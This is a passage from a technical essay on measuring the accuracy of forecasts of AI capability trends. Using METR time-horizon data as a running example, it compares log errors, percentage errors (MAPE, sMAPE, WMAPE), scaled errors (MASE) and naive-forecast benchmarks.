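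The median barely changed, but I don't think that proves it is the better summary. The excluded forecast was a real failure, and a satellite operator who acted on it would want the score to reflect that. Simms (2023), in *Predicting Geostationary 40-150 keV Electron Flux Using ARMAX*, found models that predicted highs and lows poorly, and recommends extra diagnostic tests because single measures such as the median symmetric accuracy are poor at detecting this. The median is also used outside space physics. CEOS's *ACIX II Aqua Metrics*, which documents a comparison of methods for measuring water colour from satellites, adopts Morley and colleagues' measures of accuracy and bias because they are simple to interpret and reasonably resistant to outliers.

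A backtest of AI trends has few outcomes, and the largest misses may matter most, so the mean absolute log error is a better main measure than the median. The median is worth reporting too if one value looks wrongly measured.

### Errors in the starting level and in the growth rate

A trend forecast can start from the wrong place or grow at the wrong speed. Let A₀ be where the trend actually stood at the forecast origin, F₀ the forecast's starting value, g the actual growth rate in doublings per year and ĝ the assumed one. The log error at a lead time of τ years is then

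log₂(A₀/F₀) + (g − ĝ)τ + accumulated shocks.

The first term is the level error, which is the same at every lead time. Starting from 56 minutes instead of 60 adds an error of 0.1 doublings, whether the forecast is for one month ahead or five years. The second term grows in proportion to the lead time. A doubling time of 207 days is 1.76 doublings a year and one of 131 days is 2.79, so a forecaster who assumes 207 days when the true figure is 131 falls behind by about one doubling a year. The forecast is too low by a factor of 2 after one year, 4 after two years and about 35 after five.

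The shocks also accumulate, but more slowly. In Farmer and Lafond's variance formula, K²(τ + τ²/m), the τ term comes from the shocks and the τ²/m term from a misjudged growth rate. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals m, the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. With their five-year window, a misjudged growth rate accounts for half the expected squared error at five years ahead and 80% at 20 years.

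Kwa and colleagues say they are more confident in the slope of their trend than in any particular model's time horizon. But in a long forecast, a small error in the slope eventually adds more to the forecast error than a large error in the level.

In the running example, the error at 273 days is 1.4 times the error at 51 days. If a slow growth rate were the whole problem, the errors would be proportional to lead time and the ratio would be more than five. A straight line through the three errors starts at about 0.7 doublings at lead time zero and rises by about half a doubling a year. On that reading, the 207-day trend grew too slowly, but this accounts for only about 0.4 of the 1.09 doublings by which the forecast missed Claude Opus 4.5.

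Most of the miss had occurred by o3's release. The best time horizon rose from 60 to 121 minutes in 51 days, faster than even the 89-day slope. Kwa and colleagues found o3 significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) and suggest that growth may have been faster in 2024 and early 2025. The jump could also be temporary noise, if Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a low starting point or o3 was high by chance, or it could be a lasting shock. Three errors are too few to distinguish these explanations, but they show that changing only the slope would not have fixed the forecast.

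### When to report an error per year

Dividing each log error by its lead time gives an error per year, which is useful for pooling forecasts with different lead times. This makes sense when most of the error comes from the growth rate, because the result then estimates g − ĝ. That usually requires long lead times and a well-measured starting level.

Dividing the error by lead time would mislead in the running example. It gives 5.5 doublings a year for o3, 2.3 for GPT-5 and 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. The figure for o3 is so large because it spreads a jump over 51 days and then scales it up to a year. If the error per year falls steadily as lead time grows, that is a sign that part of the error was there from the start.

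Researchers who study technology costs more often average the errors separately at each lead time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) did this to compare Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall with cumulative production. It first divided each log error by the technology's volatility, so that erratic series didn't dominate the average. The two laws' errors had the same sign and similar size in the vast majority of cases. Wright's law looked slightly better at the longest lead times, but few forecasts reached that far.

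The meaning of an annual error rate also depends on which measure of error grows linearly with lead time. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier study's finding that technology forecasts degrade at a typical rate of 2.5% per year, but it was the square root of the log error that rose linearly. The log error itself would then grow with the square of the lead time, and after ten years it would be a hundred times its value after one.

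A backtester can avoid the problem by plotting log error against lead time before choosing a rate. If the errors lie near a straight line through zero, one figure per year is a fair summary. Otherwise it is better to state the error at a few fixed lead times, such as six months and two years. (Multiplying an error in doublings by the doubling time also gives a rough error in days.)

### Zeros, tiny values and unequal stakes

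Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so log errors don't work for a company's profits, which can be negative, or for a count that is sometimes zero. They also need a scale with a true zero, because they depend on ratios. A temperature of 20°C is not physically twice 10°C, and the ratio is different in Fahrenheit.

Some analysts add one to every value before taking logs, but this makes the error depend on units again. A forecast of 4 seconds for GPT-2's time horizon of 2 seconds has a log error of −1. After adding one, the error is −0.74 if the values are in seconds and −0.05 if they are in minutes. Morley and colleagues prefer to set a measurement threshold and raise any forecast or outcome below it to the threshold because, they argue, a reading of zero doesn't mean that nothing was there. For time horizons, the threshold could be one second, the length of METR's shortest tasks.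 Morley and colleagues warn that this method makes forecasts look better than they are if values near zero are common. Someone who always forecasts zero would score very well on rare events without ever predicting one. For such data they suggest forecasting whether the value will exceed the threshold, or the probability that it will.

Very small values can also dominate the score. If a forecast gave GPT-2 a time horizon of 16 seconds instead of the measured 2, it would be off by only 14 seconds, but that is 3 doublings. In doublings, this error is larger than the three errors of the running example combined, although the largest of those was nearly three hours. Small values are often the least comparable, too. Kwa and colleagues measured the shortest time horizons mainly with single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, and they report a jump in success rates between these and the longer tasks in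 their other test sets. A backtester can start with later models or report errors separately for each period. Measuring errors in minutes would not solve the problem, because the largest values would then dominate the score.

The remaining objection is that equal log errors can have unequal consequences. Going from 2 to 4 seconds and going from 30 minutes to an hour are both one doubling, but according to Kwa and colleagues, the shortest tasks that could be economically relevant projects on their own take around an hour. The direction of a miss can also matter. A forecast that is half the outcome may do more harm to a government preparing for a dangerous capability than one that is twice the outcome, but the log error penalises them equally. Morley and colleagues included equal treatment of the two directions among their desired properties but said that the list is not universal. Someone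 who can estimate the harm from each kind of miss should score forecasts by that harm. For most published AI forecasts, nobody has stated such an estimate, so signed log errors are a reasonable default because readers can apply their own weights to misses in each direction.

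## Percentage errors and why they reward low forecasts

Businesses often measure forecast errors in percentages. The absolute percentage error (APE) of a forecast is

APE = |outcome − forecast| / outcome,

and MAPE is the average of these errors, usually multiplied by 100. In the running example, the errors for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 41%, 51% and 53%, so the MAPE is 49%. In a survey from 1982 that Gneiting cites, 9% of business respondents used percentage errors. In three later surveys, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% did.

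Percentage errors don't depend on units, so an analyst can average them over series of very different sizes. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a problem with root mean squared error, which does depend on units. In a forecasting contest with 1,001 series, a Bayesian method had the lowest root mean squared error, but a later analysis showed that five of the series almost entirely determined that ranking.

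### Low forecasts can never miss by more than 100%

A positive forecast that is too low has an APE below 100%, while one that is too high has no upper limit on its APE. The forecast of 150 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 has an APE of 53%. A forecast too high by the same factor, 683 minutes, has an APE of 113%. In general, a forecast too high by a factor of k has k times the APE of one too low by a factor of k.

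Forecasters have argued about this asymmetry since the 1980s, according to *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight. In a well-known example from 1993, a forecast of 100 has an error of 33% when the outcome is 150, but a forecast of 150 has an error of 50% when the outcome is 100. Hyndman admits that he and Anne Koehler got the direction wrong in a 2006 paper, probably because they thought of a forecast that is too high as a positive error.

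The opposing view is that MAPE is symmetric, since forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an APE of 10% when the outcome is 100. This view is also correct, because the two forecasts differ from the outcome by equal amounts instead of equal factors. Hyndman concludes that whether symmetry matters depends on the problem, and that debating it isn't particularly useful.

The APE rewards low forecasts because its denominator changes with the outcome, not because the error of a low forecast is limited to 100%. Absolute error in minutes has a similar limit, since a positive forecast that is too low for an outcome of 320 minutes can't miss by more than 320. Yet a forecaster still minimises expected absolute error by reporting the median.

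### Why the best report is below the median

Suppose a forecaster thinks outcomes of 90 and 110 are equally likely. Forecasts of 90, 100 and 110 all have an expected absolute error of 10, but their expected percentage errors are 9.1%, 10.1% and 11.1%. The forecast of 90 does best because percentage error divides the miss by the outcome, so a miss of 20 counts for less when the outcome is 110 than when it is 90.

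The same reasoning works for any distribution of positive outcomes. If f(y) is the forecaster's density, the expected APE of a report x is

E[APE] = ∫ |y − x| × f(y)/y dy.

Dividing f(y)/y by its total, k = ∫ f(y)/y dy, gives a new density, g(y) = f(y)/(k·y). The expected APE of a report x is k times its expected absolute error under g. The median minimises expected absolute error, so the best report is the median of g, which Gneiting calls the median of order −1. Because g gives more probability to low outcomes than f does, the best report is lower than the median of f, and "sometimes much lower" according to *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021).

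For a lognormal distribution, West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, gives an exact formula. Let z = ln y be normal with mean μ and standard deviation s. Dividing the density by y multiplies it by e^(−z), and completing the square gives

−(z − μ)²/(2s²) − z = −(z − (μ − s²))²/(2s²) + constant.

The reweighted distribution is also lognormal, with the same spread but its centre moved from μ to μ − s². The best report is therefore

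median × exp(−s²),

which is also the mode of the original distribution. With a spread of one doubling (s = 0.693), the factor is 0.62 and the best report for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 93 minutes instead of 150. With a spread of two doublings, the best report is only about 0.15 of the median. Squaring the percentage errors before averaging makes the bias worse. Gneiting's formula for that case gives median × exp(−1.5s²), or about 73 minutes.

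A forecaster can greatly reduce the expected absolute percentage error (APE) by reporting a number below the median. With a spread of one doubling, the median has an expected APE of 65%, while the report with the lowest expected APE has 51%. With two doublings, the figures are 218% and 83%. A forecast of zero always has an APE of 100%, so at two doublings the median's expected error is more than twice as large. The median has a higher expected error than a forecast of zero once the spread exceeds about 1.3 doublings.

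These are expected scores, and over a few outcomes the lower forecast can score worse. In the running example the outcome was 320 minutes, so a forecaster who reported 93 would have had an APE of 71% instead of 53%.

Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, note that researchers commonly use MAPE for influenza forecasts, although the functional it rewards, the median of order −1, is "nonstandard and rather exotic". Few researchers who publish a MAPE are likely to have asked forecasters to predict this median.

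### How MAPE favours slow growth rates

Suppose a backtester tries several growth rates and keeps the one with the lowest MAPE. Assume again that time horizons follow a random walk whose median doubles every 207 days and whose spread reaches one doubling after 273 days, so s² grows in proportion to lead time. In doublings, the best report after d days is

log₂(report / starting value) = d/207 − 0.693 × d/273.

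On a log scale, the forecasts with the lowest expected MAPE form a straight line with a doubling time of about 436 days. With enough forecast origins, the backtester would therefore choose a growth rate less than half the true one. The gap between the best forecast and the median widens with lead time. After 273 days the best forecast is 93 minutes and the median is 150, and after 1,092 days the best forecast is under 6 hours and the median is about 39. From about 16 months ahead, a forecast of zero has a lower expected MAPE than the true median.

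If the growth rate is uncertain too, the best report eventually starts to fall. Under Farmer and Lafond's variance formula, with the same yearly shocks and a growth rate estimated from five yearly changes, the best report peaks at just under two hours, about 2.3 years ahead, while the median keeps doubling. West points out that under a Student t distribution on the log scale, as in Farmer and Lafond's full model, the total of f(y)/y is infinite, so the reweighting fails. Every positive forecast has an infinite expected APE, and only a forecast of zero has a finite one. (West suggests cutting the distribution off at finite limits.)

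If the scatter around the trend is temporary, the spread of outcomes doesn't grow with lead time. The forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is then below the median by the same factor at every date, so percentage error rewards lowering the forecast's level rather than its slope. A backtester who can change only the growth rate would still choose one that is too slow.

### Dividing by the forecast

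The most direct fix is to divide the error by the forecast instead of the outcome. Stephan Kolassa and Roland Martin examined this and three other alternatives in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day*, according to SAS (2011). Dividing by the forecast reverses the limit, so the percentage error can never exceed 100% when a forecast is too high but has no limit when it is too low. The forecast of 150 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 now has an error of 113%, and the forecast of 683 minutes has an error of 53%.

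This measure also reverses the incentive, so it rewards high forecasts. The best forecast is the median of a distribution reweighted by y instead of 1/y, which for a lognormal is median × exp(s²). That is about 243 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. With a spread of two doublings, it is 6.8 times the median. Under the random walk above, a backtester would choose a doubling time of about 136 days instead of 207. A forecaster can also keep the score below 100% by forecasting an extremely large number, so this measure is no safer than MAPE for a series that might grow very fast.

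### Symmetric MAPE

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides the error by the average of outcome and forecast:

sMAPE = average of 200 × |outcome − forecast| / (outcome + forecast).

Swapping the outcome and the forecast leaves the symmetric MAPE unchanged, so the forecasts of 150 and 683 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 both score 72%. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) objected in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE* that the measure isn't symmetric for forecasts equally far above and below the outcome. For an outcome of 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5% and one of 110 scores 9.5%. The gap is wider for larger errors, with a forecast of 50 scoring 67% and one of 150 scoring 40%. Goodwin and Lawton also found that the score doesn't always rise with the absolute error. A forecast of 160 misses by more than a forecast of 50 but scores only 46%.

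Their objection is decisive for someone who cares about equal differences, such as a shop manager counting unsold stock. It matters much less for a series that grows exponentially, where errors by equal factors should usually count equally. With e as the log error in natural logs, the sMAPE of a single forecast is

200 × tanh(|e|/2).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its argument for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. So sMAPE tracks the log error for small misses but levels off at 200% for large ones. A miss by a factor of 10 scores 164% and a miss by a factor of 100 scores 196%, so sMAPE hardly distinguishes a bad long-range forecast from a much worse one.

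If a forecaster's belief is lognormal, reporting the median gives the lowest expected sMAPE. For other beliefs, the best report can be far from the median. For example, if a forecaster gives a 45% chance to 100 minutes, 10% to 200 and 45% to 1,000, the median is 200 minutes. Reporting 200 minutes has an expected sMAPE of 90%, but reporting 100 minutes has an expected sMAPE of 80%.

Published sMAPE figures are also hard to compare. Hyndman found several definitions in use, one exactly half of another, and couldn't reproduce the published results of the M3 forecasting competition with any of them. New variants keep appearing. In 2025 the forecasting magazine Foresight published one for series with many zeros, along with a commentary in which Kolassa called for simulations to show what any error measure does.

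### Dividing by the total

Totals-weighted percentage error (WMAPE) is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the outcomes. In the running example, the errors add up to 330 minutes and the outcomes to 655, so WMAPE is 50%. *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* (2022) describes it as a normalised mean absolute error. On any fixed set of outcomes, WMAPE and mean absolute error rank methods in the same order.

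When there are many outcomes of similar size, the total that WMAPE divides by hardly depends on any one of them, so the best forecast is close to the median. With a single outcome, WMAPE is the same as APE and rewards low forecasts just as much. A growing series falls between these cases because the last few outcomes make up most of the total. Those outcomes also dominate the errors, as they do in any score measured in minutes.

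Dividing the error by the average of the earlier data has a related weakness. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise* (2019) warns that on a series with a trend, that average can change dramatically as new data arrive.

The ranking of forecasts can depend on whether large outcomes count for more. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares three sets of predictions for areas of different sizes, and MAPE ranks them in the opposite order from a loss that gives large areas more weight. In the baseline, every area has an error of 2% and the weighted loss is 11.08. The second set is more accurate in every area except the smallest, where it is worse. Its MAPE is higher, at 2.5%, but its weighted loss is only 2.9. The third set generally has smaller percentage errors than the baseline but a big miss in the largest area, so its MAPE is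 lower, at 1.97%, and its weighted loss is higher, at 18.19.

### Four growth rates, five measures

The next table shows the scores of four forecasts for the running example, all starting from 60 minutes. Three use the doubling times from METR's data, and the fourth uses an invented doubling time of 75 days, which is too fast.

| Assumed doubling time | MAPE | Error divided by forecast | sMAPE | WMAPE | Mean absolute log error (doublings) |
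|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 49% | 97% | 65% | 50% | 0.97 |
| 131 days | 30% | 43% | 35% | 27% | 0.51 |
| 89 days | 28% | 24% | 25% | 33% | 0.37 |
| 75 days | 61% | 35% | 42% | 78% | 0.64 |

Measured in doublings, the 75-day trend's forecasts are clearly better than the 207-day trend's. MAPE reverses that order because the 75-day trend forecasts 748 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an error of 134%, while the 207-day trend's errors are all below 54%. When the error is divided by the forecast instead of the actual value, the 75-day trend scores better than even the 131-day trend.

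WMAPE ranks the 131-day trend first because the 89-day trend overshoots Claude Opus 4.5 by 183 minutes, which is most of the 89-day trend's total error. Only sMAPE ranks the trends in the same order as the log error. Three outcomes can't establish which growth rate was right, but the table shows how much the ranking depends on the denominator.

### When percentage errors are good enough

Almost everyone understands "off by 8%", but few people outside technical fields would understand "off by 0.11 doublings". *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) adds that percentages suit finance, where people often measure gains and losses in relative terms, and pricing, where customers may react to relative changes. It also cites a contest in forecasting electricity consumption that used MAPE.

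For small errors, the APE nearly equals the absolute log error in natural logs. The next table shows where the two start to diverge, with the log error multiplied by 100.

| Forecast wrong by a factor of | Log error × 100 | APE if too low | APE if too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.9 | 4.8% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 9.5 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 1.25 | 22 | 20% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 41 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 69 | 50% | 100% |
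| 4 | 139 | 75% | 300% |

The choice between the absolute percentage error (APE) and the log error makes little difference for errors up to about 10%. At 25%, the APE is more than a tenth larger or smaller than the log error.

The incentive to forecast low is also weak when the spread is small. With a standard deviation of 5%, the best forecast under MAPE is only a quarter of a percent below the median, and with 20% it is about 4% below. Under the random walk assumed for time horizons, the best forecast is already 5% below the median one month ahead, so MAPE is safe only for very short forecasts of that series.

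A small spread doesn't help if outcomes can be zero, because the APE is then undefined or infinite. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found this problem in ordinary data, such as monthly stock returns and sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. One workaround replaces the APE with a separate penalty whenever the outcome is zero. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* uses a version of this and notes that it can push the best report even lower, often to zero when most of the probability is on zero or low values.

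## Errors scaled by a naive forecast

A MAPE of 8% can be excellent or poor, depending on how much the series moves. One way to judge it is to compare the forecast's errors with those of a naive forecast, such as repeating the last value. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* explains that series that change a lot over the forecast period are harder to predict, so their errors should be judged by a different standard.

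### Mean absolute scaled error

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler applied four simple forecasting methods to the stock returns, the lubricant sales and a series from the M3 competition, and most common error measures became infinite or undefined. Zeros in the data, which break percentage errors, were only part of the problem. The M3 series sometimes had the same value twice in a row, so a naive forecast that repeats the last value had zero error, and any measure that divides by that error was dividing by zero.

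Their proposal, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides by an average instead:

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the average of |outcome − forecast| / Q, where Q = (1/(T−1)) × Σ |y(t) − y(t−1)|, summed from t = 2 to T.

Here y(1) to y(T) are the values up to the forecast origin, and Q is the average absolute error from predicting that each value will equal the one before it. Dividing an error by Q cancels the units, and Q is zero only if every past value is the same. Of the measures in Hyndman and Koehler's comparison, only MASE worked on all three series. For data with a yearly pattern, analysts usually compute Q from the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one year earlier.

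Q depends only on past data, so neither the forecaster nor the outcome can change it, and MASE is absolute error divided by a constant. Like absolute error, it rewards forecasting the median, and on a single series with one forecast origin the two measures rank methods in the same order. The scaling matters only when averaging over several series or origins, or when interpreting the size of the number.

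### What a score of 1 means

A MASE below 1 means that the forecasts' average absolute error was smaller than the naive forecast's average one-step-ahead error on the historical data. The forecasts may still have done worse than the naive forecast on the outcomes being scored. Repeating the last value scores 1 on the historical data by construction, but it can score above or below 1 on later data. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) makes this point about monthly data from the M4 forecasting competition, where the seasonal naive forecast's MASE compares its errors over 18 new months with its own past errors.

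MASE also depends on the lead time. On a random walk without drift, repeating the last value misses by about 2.9 times the one-step error on average over lead times of 1 to 18 steps, so a MASE of 2 over that range would be good. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that MASE values from forecasts of different lengths aren't comparable for this reason. It suggests computing Q at the same lead time as the forecasts, a solution it credits to Hyndman and Koehler, although this makes the measure harder to calculate and explain.

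### Why the scale fails on a growing series

Suppose a series has the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the next value is 64 and the forecast was 48. The past naive errors are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which average 6.2. The forecast missed by 16, so its MASE is 16/6.2, or 2.58. Repeating the last value would have missed by 32 and scored 5.16. The forecast had half the error of the naive forecast, but both scores are far above 1 because most of the past errors come from when the series was small.

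When a series only rises, the steps in Q add up to the last value minus the first. Q therefore depends only on those two values and the number of steps between them. For a series that doubles at every step, repeating the last value scores

(T − 1) / (1 − y(1)/y(T)).

The naive forecast's score is 5.16 with six past values and 10.01 with eleven. The forecast is the same in both cases, but its score nearly doubles because the backtester included more history.

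The running example has the same problem. The highest time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If ten record-setting models made up that history, Q would be about 6.7 minutes, and the average miss of 110 minutes would give a MASE of 16.5. If METR had measured nine more record-setters between those two, Q would halve and the MASE would double to 33.

Taking logs first removes the dependence on level. In base 2 the series becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and every past naive error is 1. The forecast of 48 misses by log₂(64/48) = 0.415 doublings, so its scaled error is also 0.415, well below 1. But continuing the doubling would have given a forecast of 64, with no error. On a log scale, repeating the last value produces errors that are mostly growth, so a score of 0.415 means only that the forecast missed by less than one step's growth.

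### Scaling by a trend instead

A harder test is to compare the forecast with a random walk with drift. With z(t) = log₂ y(t), its growth per step is

b = (z(T) − z(1)) / (T − 1).

From step t − h, the drift forecast for step t is z(t−h) + h·b. The average size of its past errors at a lead time of h steps is

Q(h) = (1/(T−h)) × Σ |z(t) − z(t−h) − h·b|, summed from t = h+1 to T.

The scaled error is the absolute log error at lead time h divided by Q(h). Subtracting h·b removes the steady growth, so Q(h) measures only the shocks around it.

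For example, suppose the past values were 1, 2.5, 6.1, 8.6, 13.9 and 32, with base-2 logs of 0, 1.3, 2.6, 3.1, 3.8 and 5. Growth still averages one doubling per step, and the individual steps differ from that by +0.3, +0.3, −0.5, −0.3 and +0.2, so Q(1) is 0.32. The forecast of 48 now has a scaled error of 1.30, so it missed by more than the drift forecast typically did. Ordinary MASE is still 2.58, because the series again rises from 1 to 32 in five steps. Depending on the scale, the same forecast can therefore score 0.415 and appear skilled, or score 1.30.

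One drawback of this remedy appears in the doubling series. If past growth was perfectly steady, Q(h) is zero and any miss has an infinite score. Real series aren't that smooth, but a short run of regular growth can make the scale tiny by luck.

Short histories also make the scale unreliable. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated a seasonal series many times and calculated MASE's denominator for each copy. The denominator's standard deviation across copies was 33% of its mean with 24 months of history, which gives only 12 yearly differences, and 9% with 200 months. On another simulated process it stayed at 34% to 44% at every length. They concluded that the absolute level of MASE is imprecise in such cases, but that comparisons between methods on the same series are much less affected because the methods share a denominator.

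Long lead times need even more history. In the six-value example, Q(h) is 0.32, 0.43, 0.40, 0.25 and 0 at lead times of one to five steps. On a random walk, errors should keep growing with lead time, but here b comes from the first and last values, so the drift line passes through both and the five-step error is zero. A backtester could estimate b at each past date from earlier data only, but this leaves fewer errors to average.

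Finally, AI models have no regular release schedule, so the length of "one step" depends on which models the analyst includes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) plots 32 models from METR's data, released between February 2019 and November 2025, and fits a trend to the ten OpenAI models with "gpt" in their names. The average gap between releases is about 80 days for all 32 models and about 274 days for the ten. The paper fits its trend to calendar days. A backtester can also base the scale on calendar days by subtracting the growth expected over each gap from the observed change and dividing the remainder by the square root of the gap in days. This method assumes a random walk and amounts to scaling by the series' own volatility, as Farmer and Lafond do.

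### Comparing errors on the same outcomes

A backtester can avoid historical scales by scaling errors by the naive forecast's error over the test period. The simplest version, the relative mean absolute error, is the method's mean absolute error divided by the naive forecast's on the same outcomes. A value below 1 means the method beat the naive forecast. A skill score is 1 minus such a ratio, so 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the method matched the naive forecast, and a negative score means it did worse.

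The next table compares the errors, in doublings, of the 207-day trend from the running example with those of three naive forecasts. All three naive forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes. The drift forecasts calculate their growth rates from a first and a last value, with either GPT-2 (a doubling every 204 days) or GPT-4 (every 174 days) as the first.

| Naive forecast | Its forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 (minutes) | Its mean absolute log error | Skill of the 207-day trend |
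|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 60 | 1.75 | 45% |
| Drift since GPT-2 | 152 | 0.96 | −1% |
| Drift since GPT-4 | 178 | 0.82 | −18% |

The trend's mean absolute log error is 0.97 doublings in every row. The trend beats a forecast that repeats the last value but does worse than a drift forecast from the two years before the origin. It is about as good as a drift forecast that uses the whole history, because the two have nearly the same slope. A published skill score therefore means little unless the author names the naive forecast, and usage varies. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, the baseline repeats the last observed value. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses "naive forecast" for continuing the trend in AI capabilities, at 0.55 units a year on its own scale.

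For a growing series, there is a simple condition for including drift. Suppose the series is a random walk with growth b per step and shocks of standard deviation σ, and the forecaster estimates the growth from m past steps. At a lead time of h steps, the expected squared errors are

- h²b² + hσ² for repeating the last value
- h²σ²/m + hσ² for the drift forecast, as in Farmer and Lafond's variance formula.

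The drift forecast beats the last value when the growth per step, b, is larger than σ/√m, the standard error of its estimate. Under the random walk assumed for time horizons, growth over 207 days is one doubling and σ over the same period is 0.87 doublings, so drift would help even if growth were estimated from a single past step. The last value is therefore an easy forecast to beat for such a series.

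Dividing each error by the naive forecast's error on the same outcome, then averaging the ratios, is much less safe. The denominator, |y − last value|, is close to zero whenever the outcome lands near the last value. If the forecaster gives such outcomes appreciable probability, every forecast except the last value itself has an infinite expected penalty. Repeating the last value always scores exactly 1, so this average rewards copying the naive forecast.

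### Averaging ratios over several series

A backtest that covers several benchmarks or forecast origins has to average its errors. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, give an example in which a method's error is half the naive forecast's on one series and twice the naive forecast's on another. The arithmetic mean of the two ratios is 1.25, so the naive forecast looks better. But dividing the naive forecast's errors by the method's instead gives ratios of 2 and ½, which also average 1.25, so the method looks better.

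The geometric mean, which averages the logs of the ratios and converts back, gives 1 either way. It also makes the ranking independent of the benchmark. For methods A and B and any benchmark C,

GM(A/C) / GM(B/C) = GM(A/B),

because C's errors cancel. Davydenko and Fildes show that when MASE pools several series, it is an arithmetic mean of such ratios, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. It therefore penalises a bad series more than it rewards an equally good one, and a short series with a tiny denominator can dominate it.

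Their alternative, the average relative MAE, first divides the two methods' mean absolute errors within each series, on the same outcomes, and then takes a geometric mean:

AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ n(i) × ln r(i) / Σ n(i) ),

where r(i) is the ratio for series i and n(i) is its number of forecasts. They tried it on 412 product sales series from a consumer goods manufacturer, whose staff had revised the software's forecasts. By AvgRelMAE the revisions cut errors by 10% on average. MASE also improved, from 0.96 to 0.90, but MAPE rose from 48% to 57%, which would suggest that the staff had done harm.

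Taking the geometric mean of individual error ratios, without first averaging within each series, introduces its own distortion. Davydenko and Fildes compare a method whose errors are heavy-tailed with one whose errors are normal and have the same variance. The methods tie on squared error, but the geometric mean relative absolute error is about 0.69 in favour of the heavy-tailed method. Taking logs heavily rewards near-exact forecasts, and the heavy-tailed method produces more of these, along with occasional very large errors. AvgRelMAE reduces to this measure when each series has only one forecast, although Davydenko and Fildes say the effect is usually negligible with more than five.

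Recent forecasting benchmarks have adopted geometric averaging. *It's TIME* (2026) divides each model's score by that of a seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean of the ratios over its tasks. *fev-bench* (2025) turns the geometric mean into a skill score and limits every ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that extreme tasks don't dominate. With these limits, the ranking can depend on the baseline when a ratio falls outside them. One very low ratio can also still outweigh many high ones. If a model's error is 50% higher than the baseline's on nine tasks and zero on a tenth, the zero ratio is raised to 0.01 and the geometric mean is 0.91, which gives a skill score of +9%.

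### Testing whether a difference is real

One method may score better than another on a finite set of outcomes by luck. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which averages the difference between the two methods' penalties across dates and divides by the standard error of that average. If the methods are equally accurate and there are many forecasts, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution. This holds only if the differences have a finite mean and variance.

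Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, argues for MASE because it divides every absolute error by the same constant, so the scaled errors keep whatever finite mean and variance the absolute errors have. Relative errors don't, because each is divided by the corresponding error of the naive forecast, which can be almost zero. He simulated two models, each missing one of the two variables that drove the series, compared 1,000 forecasts from each, and repeated this 10,000 times. The statistic for testing whether the models were equally accurate followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors, but was far from normal for relative errors, MAPE and sMAPE.

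The argument is right, but it supports MASE less than it seems to. The scaling constant appears in both the average difference and its standard error, so it cancels, and the test gives the same result for MASE as for plain absolute error. Log errors also meet the test's requirements if their variance is finite. Franses's simulated series are centred on zero, where percentage errors perform worst. Time horizons stay well above zero, so the bias of percentage errors toward low forecasts is a stronger reason not to use them there than his result is.

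Backtests of AI trends are limited mainly by the small number of outcomes. Ebrahim and colleagues decided against the Diebold–Mariano test for their real data because three forecast origins per series left it without power, even with small-sample corrections. The running example has one origin and three outcomes, so no choice of measure would make a significance test informative.

### Naive forecasts of AI benchmark scores

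*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on naive forecasts of AI scores. It covers 19 open-source model configurations (13 models, six of them also run with reasoning mode on) and 12 sets of dated questions on subjects such as patents, court cases and medical papers. Each series tracks one fixed model's score on questions from successive years or months, so the scores change because the questions do. At each date, a forecaster had to predict the next score from earlier ones alone.

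The usual practice of pooling all past questions into one average amounts to forecasting the historical mean. At yearly resolution, that forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.031 on a scale where a perfect score is 1. Repeating the last score had an error of 0.020, about a third less. The next table restates their results as relative mean absolute errors, with repeating the last score as the benchmark. Its last column covers LiveCodeBench, a continuously updated set of programming problems, for which they used published results from 28 models.

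| Method | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.82 |
| Linear trend | 1.38 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Damped trend | 1.18 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| ARIMA | 1.13 | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.04 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.04 |

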